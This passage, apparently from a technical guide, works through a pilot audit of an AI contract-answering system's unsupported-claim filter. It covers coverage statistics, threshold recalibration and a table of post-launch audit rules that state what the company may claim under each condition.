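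In a pilot, the company draws 82 contract responses at random. The filter leaves 21 of them empty, and 14 of the other 61 contain an unsupported claim, while the audit allowed two failures. Coverage among the non-empty responses is 77%, with a 95% interval from 65% to 86%, so the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance. Counting empty responses as correct would raise coverage to 83%.

This result triggers recalibration, for which the company can reuse the audit labels. The labels give the lowest safe threshold for each of the 14 failed responses and show that it is at most 0.74 for the other 68. For 95% confidence in 90% coverage, the binomial rule from the previous section selects the 79th-lowest of the 82 thresholds. Since 68 of them are at most 0.74, the new threshold is the 11th-lowest of the 14 higher values, say 0.93.

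The company can now say, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of responses to similar contract questions contain no unsupported claim, counting empty responses as correct. It can't yet say this about non-empty answers alone. To do so, it would need a second audit of fresh responses at the new threshold. The higher threshold will probably leave more responses empty.

After launch, the company could use these rules:

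| Event | Action | What the company may claim meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled alarm | Audit the current stream | The earlier result, with its date, and that the inputs may have changed |
| New writing model or type of contract | Audit before release | No coverage figure for the new inputs |
| Three months without an alarm | Audit anyway | The last result, with its date |
| Failed audit | Recalibrate, with people checking answers | The failure rate in the audit, with its interval |
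| New verifier or labelling standard | Recalibrate | No coverage figure for the new setup |

The quarterly audit is meant to detect changes that unlabelled tests can't. If the verifier passes, the company can keep its threshold, but the result applies only to the period the audited responses came from.
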